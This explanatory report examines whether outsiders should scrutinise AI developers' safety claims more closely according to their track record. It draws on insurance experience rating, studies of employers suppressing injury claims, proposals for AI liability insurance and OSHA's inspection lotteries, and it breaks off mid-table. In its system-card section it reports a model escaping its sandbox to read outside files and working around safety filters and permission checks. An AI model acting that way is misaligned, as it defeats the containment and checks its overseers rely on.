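# Setting scrutiny of AI developers' safety claims by their track record

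## What does it mean to set scrutiny by track record?

Setting scrutiny by track record means that outsiders look more closely at an AI developer whose earlier statements about safety proved wrong, or that broke its own commitments, and less closely at one whose statements held up. Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and publish the results themselves. Regulators, customers and independent researchers mostly take those results on trust, because checking them takes time, money and access to the model. Other fields have long used past performance to decide how to treat firms. Insurers charge more to firms with bad accident histories, and inspectors return sooner to factories that broke the rules.

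Suppose that two developers, Alder and Birch, release new models in the same week. Each publishes a claim that its model cannot give serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. An independent evaluator has enough biologists to retest only one of the models. The models score about equally on public benchmarks, and the companies are about the same size. Outsiders have checked twenty earlier safety claims from each company. All of Alder's claims held, but six of Birch's failed. Based on track record alone, the evaluator would retest Birch's model, but whether that is the right choice depends on what the six failures were about and on how both companies will behave once they know how evaluators choose.

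The shortage of staff in this example is realistic. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks from AI, describes one such retest in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Its staff got access to OpenAI's model on October 26 and delivered their final report on November 13, four days before the public release. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more.

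### System cards and safety frameworks

Alder and Birch each published a system card, a developer's own account of a new model's safety tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It has chapters on weapons risks, hacking, harmful requests, the model's own misbehaviour and its general abilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

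Anthropic separates two levels of danger in biology. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use existing weapons. Anthropic assumes that its model has reached this level. At the higher level, a model could replace the few specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concludes that its model falls short of this level, but admits to "some uncertainty". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has one set of biology tests for a "High" level and another for a "Critical" one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records its decision in July 2025 to treat a product as High in biology and chemistry, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models have the same rating. So these two developers no longer make the claim in the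 example, in its broad form, about their best models, and the claim still at issue is about new weapons.

That claim rests on two very different kinds of evidence, test scores and expert opinion. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would slip past DNA suppliers' screening, and it met all the criteria for one of ten viruses. Biologists who worked with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic weighed all this evidence and reached a judgement.

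An outsider can rerun a score, but the judgement is harder to check because Anthropic does not derive it from the scores by a fixed rule. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for the next model, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached the higher biology level, but asked what kind of higher number would have changed the answer. This matters for any scheme that tallies a developer's record, because a safety claim can only enter that record if someone else could in principle find it false.

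The levels come from a different document, the safety framework, which is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve of these frameworks. It reports that all twelve describe safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Developers began writing these policies voluntarily in 2023, but California has since required large developers to publish them. All twelve frameworks also provide for revision. A developer can therefore avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first, so anyone judging its conduct needs to know which version was in force at the time.

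Outsiders depend on both documents because the developer holds nearly all the other information. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Sometimes the test material is private too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model predicts the outcomes of biology experiments. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet published. Keeping them private makes sense because the answers might otherwise have been in the model's training data, but it also means that nobody can repeat the test without OpenAI's help.

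Developers do invite outsiders to test their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator. But participation is voluntary, and evaluators rely on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, as Brundage and colleagues note. If an evaluator decides to retest Birch, Birch may decline.

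### Three kinds of record

"Track record" can mean at least three things. A compliance record shows how often a firm has followed the rules and kept its own commitments. An accuracy record shows how often its statements have proved correct when someone else checked them. An outcome record lists the firm's accidents, injuries or incidents.

Ranking developers by outcomes, by compliance and by accuracy can give very different results. Suppose Alder had twelve incidents last year and published an account of every one. It also released two models before their system cards were ready, although its safety framework promised the cards first. Birch met all its deadlines and has one known incident. Alder has the worse record on outcomes and compliance but the better record on accuracy. An evaluator who ranks the two by incidents will scrutinize Alder more, even though every Alder claim that anyone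 has checked was true.

For the biology claim, accuracy seems the most relevant of the three, because the question is whether a statement is true. Incidents are a poor guide here. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no history for estimating its rate, and most of the incidents developers have had are of other kinds. Incidents also come to light unevenly, so Birch's single incident may mean that Birch is careful or that it does not look for incidents.

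In one example from Anthropic's card, an outside testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it. Its own monitoring also caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A regulator who adds each of these incidents to an outcome record penalizes Anthropic for having looked. If anything, the disclosures are mild evidence that Anthropic's cards are candid.

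A developer's record for accuracy depends on how its errors are counted. In April, a day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. In June, two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it fixed mislabelled figures and a wrong test setting. Counting these errors the same way as errors found by others would give developers a reason to leave their mistakes uncorrected. It would also treat a wrong label as equal to a wrong conclusion about weapons.

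### What scrutiny consists of

Closer scrutiny can range from requesting a few files to halting a product launch. The lightest form is a document request, in which the checker asks for incident reports, release checklists or the full version of a risk assessment, and compares them with what the developer published. This can show that the developer's records don't match its promises, but it works less well if the developer leaves things out of the documents.

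Rerunning a test gives more direct evidence, though the comparison needs a margin of error. Anthropic recently updated how it runs the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. With the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard the shifts as meaningful, which seems right for differences of this size. So a checker whose rerun differs from the published score by 0.04 has probably not found a false claim.

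Some faults show up only with deeper access to the model. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one without the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests. On a task about evading DNA screening, an early unfiltered version refused only 2.1% of requests. Earlier OpenAI models, tested in the same way, had refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards refused every request, so an evaluator with ordinary access would have missed the fault. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

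It is unclear how that finding should count in OpenAI's record. No published claim had failed, because the system card came out later. Nobody had been harmed, and OpenAI fixed the fault within days. But an evaluator planning next year's tests would still want to remember it.

Staff interviews can reveal things that files and tests can't, such as whether the people who ran the tests had time to do them properly, or whether a manager pressed them to sign off early. A required outside audit can combine all of these methods, and the developer doesn't get to choose the questions. Brundage and colleagues grade such audits by assurance level, which rises as the auditor looks more deeply and takes less on the company's word. At lower levels, an auditor may catch errors and sloppy practice but will probably miss deliberate fraud.

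Delayed approval, the heaviest form of scrutiny, means the regulator holds back a release until someone has finished checking it. Medicines are the familiar precedent. Approval before sale became mandatory after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a drug killed more than 100 people. Delay helps find faults only by allowing time for the other methods. It also costs the developer sales, so in practice it is partly a penalty.

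### Why use a record

One reason to use a record is that it can help predict false claims. Birch's six failures may have a common cause, such as rushed testing or managers who overrule their testers. If that cause is still there, the next false claim is more likely to come from Birch than from Alder. The record may also help the evaluator decide what to check first at Birch. If five of the six failures concerned safeguards and none concerned biology scores, it makes sense to test the safeguards before the scores.

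The other reason is deterrence. A developer that expects closer inspection after a false claim has a motive to get its claims right. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who anticipate outside review in general may invest earlier in stronger protections. Setting scrutiny by record would strengthen the incentive, because each failure would bring more interviews and perhaps a later launch the next time, while a run of accurate claims would bring somewhat less scrutiny.

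The two reasons, prediction and deterrence, favour different designs. An evaluator who only wants to predict can keep the selection method secret, and perhaps should, so that developers cannot game it, but deterrence requires that developers know in advance what will trigger an inspection. The two aims also conflict if Birch replaces its whole testing team. Its old failures then predict less, so an evaluator interested only in prediction would give them less weight. A regulator interested in deterrence would hesitate to do the same, because developers could then easily escape the consequences of past failures by reorganising.

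Deterrence also assumes that developers dislike scrutiny. They probably do dislike delays and demands for internal records, but it is less clear that they dislike audits. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage with customers. If this is right, sending the auditors to Birch might help Birch if it passes.

### Scrutiny by capability, size or promises

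Most existing rules and proposals set scrutiny by something other than a developer's track record. Brundage and colleagues mainly use capability, recommending a basic audit for models no more than a year behind the best and a deeper one for the most advanced developers, for instance those that in the past year had a system within three months of the state of the art. California's Senate Bill 53 uses developer size as a criterion, requiring a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out duties that developers take on by signing it.

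None of these tests separates Alder from Birch, which differ only in their histories. They are equally capable, about equally large and, we assume, bound by the same promises. The other tests still matter because a developer's record helps show how likely a claim is to be false, but the harm a false claim could do depends on capability. An honest developer with the most powerful model in the world may well deserve more checking than a careless one whose model can do little damage.

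A developer that promises little gives outsiders little to check. Brundage and colleagues see this problem in audits generally, and want auditors to check companies against outside standards as well as their own claims. Similarly, a developer could keep a perfect accuracy record by claiming almost nothing, so a scheme that rewards accuracy must also settle which claims every developer has to make.

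## Does insurance experience rating prevent accidents or hide them?

Workers' compensation insurance pays for medical care and lost wages when people get hurt at work. Insurers, or public boards in Canada, set each employer's premium partly by its own past losses, a practice called experience rating. An employer with a bad record pays more, which gives it a reason to make the work safer, but also a reason to keep injuries from becoming claims. Claims usually fall when experience rating begins or gets stronger, but part of the fall is probably because fewer injuries are reported, and evidence on the worst injuries is limited.

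### How a record changes a premium

The insurer first groups the employer with others in the same line of work and sets a standard rate for the group. It then multiplies that rate by a number for the individual employer, the modification. In simplified form:

modification = Z × (actual losses / expected losses) + (1 − Z)

Expected losses are what an average employer of the same size and industry would have had. Z is the credibility weight, the share of the rating based on the employer's own record. Every employer in the group pays the standard rate if Z is 0, and each pays in proportion to its own losses if Z is 1.

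Suppose a small employer and a large one have each had twice their expected losses. The small one has a Z of 0.1, so its modification is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 = 1.10, and it pays 10% more than the standard premium. The large one has a Z of 0.8, so its modification is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.80, and it pays 80% more.

The weight comes from a second formula:

Z = n / (n + K)

Here n is the amount of experience behind the record, for instance the number of claims an average employer of that size would have had in the rating period. K is the amount of experience a record needs to get a weight of one half. It is high if luck explains most of the differences between employers' records, and low if some workplaces really are much more dangerous than others. With a K of 9, the record of an employer with one expected claim gets a weight of 0.1, and that of an employer with 36 gets 0.8.

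The two employers deserve such different treatment because luck affects a small employer's record more. If every claim costs the same, the small employer's losses were twice the expected amount because it had two claims instead of one. An employer of the same size with average safety would have two or more claims about a quarter of the time by chance. A large employer with average safety would almost never have 72 claims when 36 were expected.

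Many rating plans also give less weight to the part of each loss above a set amount, so frequent small losses count more than a single large loss of the same total. If a plan counts only the first $10,000 of any claim, ten claims of $10,000 add $100,000 to an employer's record, but a single claim of $100,000 adds $10,000. Plans do this because the number of accidents predicts future losses better than the cost of any one accident. Whether a worker who slips on a wet floor bruises a knee or breaks her neck is mostly luck, but ten slips suggest that the floor is usually wet.

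Small claims are also the easiest to hide. *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance*, a conference presentation by Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012), gives the example of a small California employer for whom one $3,700 claim adds $12,000 in premiums over three years. That employer would save money by paying the doctor's bill itself. But they argue that a small employer always does better to report an expensive claim.

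Actual schemes vary widely. California uses three years of losses and leaves a one-year gap before the policy starts, so an accident in 2022 affects premiums in 2024, 2025 and 2026. British Columbia's 1986 scheme gave most employers a weight of 1, whatever their size, and limited the effect of luck by capping the adjustment at a third in either direction. If the group's rate was $3 per $100 of payroll, an employer paid between $2 and $4.

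### Did claims fall?

Very small employers in California are not experience rated. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study by the state's rating bureau, which analyses insured employers' claims, compared 5,309 employers that had just passed the size threshold with 2,644 that had stayed just below it. In the first year, claims per dollar of payroll fell 17% more among the newly rated employers than among the others.

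This apparently large effect is not statistically significant. The published standard error is compatible with anything from a 41% fall to a 17% rise. Most employers of this size had no claims during the four years studied, so a few accidents can change the average a lot. The bureau's own summary omits this caveat, and the estimated 17% fall should probably not carry much weight.

The same report has a better result for employers that already had a modification. Zhang and colleagues compared 14,757 employers whose modification rose from below 1 to above 1 with 226,177 other rated employers. Claims fell 3% more among employers whose modification rose above 1 in the first year and 8% more by the third, and both differences are statistically significant.

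This kind of comparison can easily mislead. A modification goes up because the employer had a bad year, and ordinary years tend to follow bad ones whatever the employer does. These employers had 200 claims per $100 million of payroll in the bad year and 121 in the next, before the higher modification took effect. Zhang and colleagues measured from the second of those years onward, so they did not credit experience rating with this drop.

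The effect was largest in construction, where claims fell 15% more by the third year. Premiums may not be the only reason, since some clients refuse bids from contractors whose modification is too high, and a modification of 1.25 or more can trigger an inspection by the state's safety agency. Medium-sized employers responded most, with an 8% relative fall, and small ones hardly responded. But Neuhauser and colleagues, who also compared small California employers on either side of the threshold, found 8 to 11% fewer claims by the third year.

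British Columbia's experience-rating scheme brought in thousands of employers within two years. In *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006) followed 4,293 firms from 1983 to 1992, none of which had been experience-rated before. Their preferred estimates, which group the firms by industry, show that minor claims fell and serious ones rose.

| Type of claim | Yearly claims per 1,000 workers | Average cost (Canadian dollars) | Change under experience rating |
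|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care only | 60.5 | $83 | −8.3% |
| Short-term disability | 64.4 | $1,807 | −8.5% |
| Long-term disability | 1.3 | $30,071 | +33.3% |
| Death | 0.05 | not given | no significant change |
| All claims | 126 | $1,381 | −8.1% |

Long-term disability claims rose by less than one per 2,000 workers a year, but these claims are very expensive. At the average costs in the table, the extra claims would cost about $12,900 a year per 1,000 workers, and the minor claims that disappeared would have cost about $10,400. This fits the study's finding that total claim costs per worker did not change significantly.

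Nearly all the firms joined the scheme in 1987, so in later years there was no large group of unrated firms for comparison. Campolieti and colleagues adjusted for unemployment, wages and payroll growth, but anything else that changed in the province in the late 1980s could have affected the results. They also estimated much larger reductions, about 21% for all claims, when they analysed individual firms instead of industries. They trust the industry figures more because, for the firm-level analysis, they had to estimate each firm's workforce from average wages in its industry.

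Ontario made its experience rating considerably stronger in 2004. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* examined data on 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. Nearly every measure improved: total claims, claims with and without lost time, days on benefits, permanent impairments, muscle and joint disorders, and sudden injuries such as fractures. However, these improvements followed existing trends, so it is hard to say how much would have happened anyway.

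The two provinces also charged for a bad record at different speeds. In Ontario, employers paid their industry's average rate and then got a rebate or a surcharge at the end of the year. In British Columbia, the premium changed gradually with past costs. *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (Institute for Work & Health, 2016) reports that claims fell further and faster among 13,000 Ontario organisations than among 6,600 in British Columbia, but that the fall lasted longer in British Columbia. Emile Tompa, who led the study, thinks gradual adjustment may make employers less tempted to manage claims aggressively for a year or two. But an employer who pays for better equipment may wait years for a lower premium.

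### Injuries that are hard to hide

All of these studies count claims, which can fall without anyone being safer. For example, an employer may persuade a worker with a sprained wrist to use sick leave instead of filing a claim. One way to tell whether fewer claims mean fewer injuries is to look at injuries too severe to hide, such as deaths.

Deaths are the cleanest measure, but there are too few for a precise estimate. In British Columbia, Campolieti and colleagues estimated a 13% fall in deaths, with so much uncertainty that deaths could have halved or risen by more than half. The province also recorded each death in the year it accepted the claim, which may be long after the death. So the study doesn't show that experience rating saves lives, but it couldn't have detected a moderate effect.

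Injuries that keep people off work are far more common. In California, by the third year, lost-time claims had fallen 11% more among the employers whose modification had risen, while all claims had fallen 8% more. If employers had mainly been hiding trivial injuries, all claims would more likely have fallen further than lost-time claims, so Zhang and colleagues take the result as some reassurance. But an employer can turn a lost-time claim into a medical-only one by bringing the worker back the next morning to answer phones, or by misreporting the absence.

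Neuhauser and colleagues tested for hidden claims by looking at the average cost per claim, which should rise if employers hide their cheapest claims. The average did not change, and they concluded that experience rating had made workplaces safer. The test is clever but detects only one kind of hiding. Reporting a three-week absence as no absence makes a claim look cheaper, so an employer that did this and also hid its cheapest claims could leave the average unchanged.

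Ontario's results point more towards firms managing claims than preventing accidents. The Institute for Work & Health also describes a 2012 study in which Tompa found that firms with more money at stake had fewer lost-time claims but more claims without lost time, more denied claims, and more claims that reopened once the employer no longer had to pay for them. Most suspiciously, these firms had more permanent impairments with no time off work. A worker can lose part of a finger and be back the next day, but there is no obvious reason why this should happen more often at firms with more money at stake.

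The rise in long-term disability in British Columbia may have a similar explanation. The scheme counted only costs within a 30-month window, and the board assessed less than half of long-term disability costs in the first three years after an injury. An employer could therefore save money by contesting a serious claim until the window closed. Campolieti and colleagues suggest that employers did contest such claims while masking minor ones, but acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from real investment in safety with their data. It is also unclear why the number of serious claims rose, since contesting them should delay or reduce them.

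The figures suggest that some employers in California prevented injuries and some in Ontario moved injuries into cheaper categories. The same firm can do both.

### How much do employers suppress?

Another approach is to ask injured workers. The Institute for Work & Health and Prism Economics and Analysis, a consultancy, did this in a study they completed in 2020 for British Columbia's compensation board. They distinguish claim suppression, in which an employer acts to discourage a worker from reporting an injury or claiming benefits, from under-claiming, in which a worker who seems entitled to benefits doesn't claim them, for whatever reason.

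Under-claiming was common. The researchers surveyed 699 people who said they had suffered a work injury or illness in the previous three years. About 400 of them had lost two or more days of work, and 53.7% of that group had made no claim. When asked why, 40% said they didn't know they were entitled to benefits or how to apply. Another 36% thought a claim wasn't worth the trouble, in many cases because their employer or sick-leave plan was still paying them. Only 12% mentioned pressure from their employer or fear of getting into trouble, or 14% including pressure from colleagues who were afraid of losing a bonus.

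The study's estimate of suppression ranges from 3.7% to 13.0% of the whole sample. The lower figure covers 26 people who lost at least two days of work and didn't claim because of pressure or fear. The higher one covers everyone whose employer asked them not to report lost time or threatened them, including those who claimed anyway. About a third of the workers who described such behaviour also said their employer had helped them file a report. The researchers consider the lower end more likely.

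Even the lower figure for suppression could in principle account for the whole 8% fall in claims that Campolieti and colleagues found. About 187 of the workers who lost two or more days did claim. If the 26 had claimed too, they would have made up 12% of the total. The comparison is very rough, because the survey took place three decades later, deliberately included more of the workers most at risk, and relied on workers' own view of whether their injury was covered.

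Paul Petrie, whose 2018 report to the board led to the study, wrote in *Claim Suppression Review* (2022) that the study showed a significant level of suppression. The Institute for Work & Health put more emphasis on the other reasons workers don't claim. The two readings are compatible. Most missing claims have nothing to do with the employer, but it is still a serious problem that one injured worker in 27 gave up a claim under pressure.

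Prism's earlier studies of Manitoba and Ontario show that estimates of claim suppression depend heavily on how it is defined. In Manitoba, its researchers telephoned 121 people whose claims recorded no lost time but looked doubtful. The Institute for Work & Health's *Suppression of workplace injury and illness claims* reports that 36% of them described at least one act of suppression, but only 20% did when the count excluded cases where the employer had just kept paying wages. Those cases are hard to classify because an employer may keep paying an injured worker out of generosity or to keep the worker quiet, and the worker may not know which.

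In Ontario, Prism worked only from files. It looked at 100 cases in which the province had charged an employer with an offence, and found signs in 48 of them that the employer had tried to prevent a claim. In nine, the employer had made open threats. These employers were already in legal trouble, so the proportion is weak evidence about other employers. Prism also reviewed 2,707 claims that recorded no lost time, chosen because the injuries seemed likely to need time off. In 46 of them, the worker had been admitted to hospital. Hospital admission is odd for an injury with no lost time, but Prism could not find out what had happened without a survey.

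None of these studies compares rated employers with unrated ones, so they can show that suppression exists but not that experience rating causes it. Employers have other reasons to want a clean record, and American firms also leave injuries out of the logs that federal safety rules require. In British Columbia, 41% of the employers whom workers described as suppressing claims offered bonuses for accident-free work, compared with 6% of the others.

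An employer can also shift injuries to another company's record. Injured Workers Online's *Experience rating* collects objections to the system Ontario adopted in 2020, including the complaint that employers can avoid higher premiums by giving dangerous jobs to temporary workers. If one of these workers is injured, the agency that supplied them may bear the cost, even though the injury happened at the employer's workplace.

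Newfoundland and Labrador has partly remedied the problem by offering a financial incentive for prompt medical reports, which often reach the compensation board before the worker's claim does. An employer has less to gain from discouraging a claim if the board already knows about the injury.

### Liability insurance for AI developers

Several legal scholars want AI developers to carry insurance against the harm their models do to others. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) presents this as an alternative to bills under which developers would choose and pay licensed private auditors. Weil expects such auditors to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before 2008, because a strict one would lose customers. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to assess developers accurately, keep watching them and require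 fixes as a condition of cover.

Weil's other main argument is that the largest harms from AI could cost far more than a developer is worth. Once a potential court judgment exceeds what the company can pay, making it larger adds no deterrence. Insurance would make more money available to pay judgments. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but it would not need to decide for itself which models were safe.

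Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds reasons why developers may take too little care without insurance. They are racing for market share, their rivals share the benefits of any safety research they pay for, and young companies tend to underestimate rare disasters. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes a narrow mandate that would require only the few most advanced developers to insure against named catastrophic risks, with limits of about $2 billion or more. The cover could not come from a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Ideally, the developers would own the insurer jointly, so that each has a stake in the others' safety.

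Basing these premiums on past losses would be difficult. A developer that has never caused a large insured loss, in an industry where such losses are rare, has an n close to zero, and therefore a Z close to zero. It would pay the standard premium whether it was careful or reckless. The standard premium is normally based on the losses of the whole group, which here is a handful of companies with almost no catastrophic losses to average. Losses may also appear long after the decisions that caused them. Trout points to asbestos, where exposures in the 1950s and 1960s led to lawsuits decades later. Experience rating does little in such cases, since the people who made the decisions may have left before the premium rises.

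Both authors reply that insurers can price a risk without a loss history. Weil would base premiums on a model's training compute, its safety tests and how widely the developer deploys it, and add a surcharge where the risk is hard to assess. In an earlier proposal, Trout (2024) suggested that a government scheme charge developers a fee for each training run, based mainly on computing power. This fee can discourage large training runs, but it gives a developer little reason to take more care with a run of a given size.

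Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on inspection scores. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) recounts that in the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor years, which was roughly right. The government's latest report at the time had estimated one per 20,000. Trout argues that AI should be easier for insurers in one respect, because they can stress-test a working model cheaply. But models change much faster than reactors, so last year's inspection may be a poor guide to this year's model.

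Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Insurers' behaviour so far gives some support to this view. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. One fear is that a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. In AI Central's *The coverage gap*, an executive at the insurance broker Aon says that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a simultaneous failure across many. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers also can't see which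 models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist.

Writers also disagree about whether independent verification or an insurance market has to come first. Fortune (2026) published an argument that verification would allow the market to develop, because insurers now have no trusted outside source on catastrophic risks. Weil expects insurers to hire the evaluators themselves once the law creates demand for cover. He concedes that this won't work for the most extreme risks, because an insurer that a catastrophe would bankrupt anyway has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For those risks, he would keep public oversight and make insurers disclose their assessments. Trout is more optimistic about catastrophes, but even $2 billion is very little compared with the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States.

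Mandatory insurance could also give developers new reasons to hide problems. Trout notes that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He would counter this with disclosure laws and liability that does not require proof of fault. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, so that a developer pays for a catastrophe it almost caused. That would let insurers learn from near misses, but it would also make a near miss expensive to admit, and outsiders often know about one only because the developer reported it.

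## What happened when OSHA chose inspections by injury record?

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in more than half of the American states and oversees state agencies that do so in the rest. In 1999, it began choosing many of its planned inspections by employers' reported injury rates. It never had enough inspectors to visit every workplace with a high rate, so it chose among them by lottery. The lottery gave researchers a much fairer comparison than they have for insurance premiums. Inspections reduced serious injuries, probably by 4% to 9%, and OSHA could have prevented more injuries with a better rule for choosing workplaces. The weak point of choosing inspections by injury record is that employers write the records themselves.

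### From injury log to inspection

Before 1999, OSHA sent its planned inspections to industries with high injury rates. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, explain that this worked badly because inspectors found many fairly safe workplaces in dangerous industries. OSHA replaced it with Site-Specific Targeting, which ranks individual workplaces. The main study of the programme is *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* by Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023). It covers the first version, which ran from 1999 to 2014. Each yearly round, as Johnson and colleagues describe it, had six steps:

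1. Employers kept a log of every work-related injury and illness, as OSHA required.
2. OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, all with at least 40 employees, and asked for the previous year's totals.
3. OSHA used two rates per 100 full-time workers. The broad rate counted injuries that led to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. The narrow rate counted only injuries that led to days away.
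4. The 3,500 or so workplaces with the highest rates went on a primary list, and the next 7,000 went on a secondary list. In 2008, a workplace made the primary list with a broad rate of at least 11 or a narrow rate of at least 9.
5. Each of OSHA's 81 area offices entered the number of workplaces on its primary list that it expected to have time for, and software drew that many at random. An office that finished could draw again, and it started on the secondary list only after working through the primary one.
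6. An inspector arrived unannounced, told the employer that its injury rate was high, looked for hazards and discussed them with managers. If there were violations, OSHA typically imposed a fine.

Workplaces on the primary list reported an average broad rate of 12.8, compared with 2.3 for all private employers. But OSHA ranked them on a single year's figures, which were about two years old when the inspector came. In insurance terms, it gave one year of experience a credibility weight of 1. At a workplace with 40 full-time workers, a single injury could decide whether it made the list, because four injuries make a rate of 10, below the 2008 cutoff, and five make a rate of 12.5, above it.

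### Did inspections reduce injuries?

Injuries tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection. The lottery accounts for this because each office visited a random selection of the listed workplaces.

Johnson and colleagues used the lists for 2001 to 2010 in the 29 states that OSHA regulates directly. They kept only the area offices that drew part of a list by lottery, and dropped workplaces that OSHA had listed because it doubted their figures. This left 16,141 cases, of which 6,977 were picked in the lottery and 9,164 were not. A workplace that appeared on the lists in two different years counts as two cases. More than half of the cases were in manufacturing.

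The draw only partly determined which workplaces OSHA inspected. By the end of the following year, OSHA had inspected 73% of the workplaces it had drawn and 6% of the others. Three years later, the shares were 78% and 28%, because a workplace not picked in one draw could be picked in another.

In the year of the draw and the four years after it, the workplaces that the lottery picked had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) than the comparison group. The effect of an actual inspection must be larger, because some of the picked workplaces were never inspected and some in the comparison group were. Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

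This figure is somewhat uncertain, since the 3.5% difference is only about twice its standard error. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the research, emphasises a simpler estimate that follows the plan the researchers registered in advance. By that estimate, each inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries, over four years. The result narrowly misses statistical significance, and Arnold Ventures calls it "highly suggestive". This estimate is probably too low, though, because it doesn't adjust for the comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected later.

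Preventing even 0.8 serious injuries would easily justify the roughly $3,400 OSHA spent per inspection. Johnson and colleagues estimate that one serious injury costs society $53,529, so preventing 0.8 of them is worth about $43,000. This leaves out what employers spent on fixing hazards, but Arnold Ventures reports no significant effect on any of the business outcomes in the study, such as sales, employment and survival.

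The same three researchers had found a similar result in an earlier study. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell 9.4% relative to the comparison group (margin of error 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell 26% (8% to 51%), so both estimates are imprecise. According to Capital & Main, the improvement lasted at least four years, and savings came from both small and large compensation claims. The savings on large claims are some evidence that employers were not just hiding small injuries.

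Li and Singleton instead compared workplaces just above the cutoff for the primary list with those just below it, which had almost the same injury rate but a much lower chance of inspection. Inspections cut the broad rate by 1.8 injuries per 100 workers, or 20%, in the following year. The effect was clearest in manufacturing. They found no effect in later years, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

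The Labor Department's own evaluation (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016, *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program*) found no significant effect. It included a separate trial with 2,520 worksites and a comparison of worksites on either side of the cutoffs. But it could rule out only a drop of more than 40% in injury rates, so it is compatible with all the other results.

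The threat of an inspection might also make employers take more care. Johnson and colleagues tested this at the cutoffs, where a slightly higher injury rate raised the chance of an inspection by about 31 percentage points. Among workplaces that the lottery had passed over, those just above a cutoff had about as many injuries the next year as those just below. Peto and colleagues tested letters warning employers about their high injury rates and found no significant effect.

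However, employers had little chance to respond to the threat of inspection, because OSHA did not tell them they were on the list and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year. The theory that firms comply to stay out of a closely inspected group assumes they know which group they are in. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether a scheme for AI developers would work if it published its triggers in advance.

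### Most injuries or most preventable injuries?

A regulator can send an inspector where it expects the most injuries or where it expects an inspection to prevent the most. Suppose that OSHA can inspect only one of three workplaces, with these invented figures:

| Workplace | Workers | Injuries per 100 workers | Expected injuries | Reduction from an inspection | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
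| Sawmill | 50 | 12 | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
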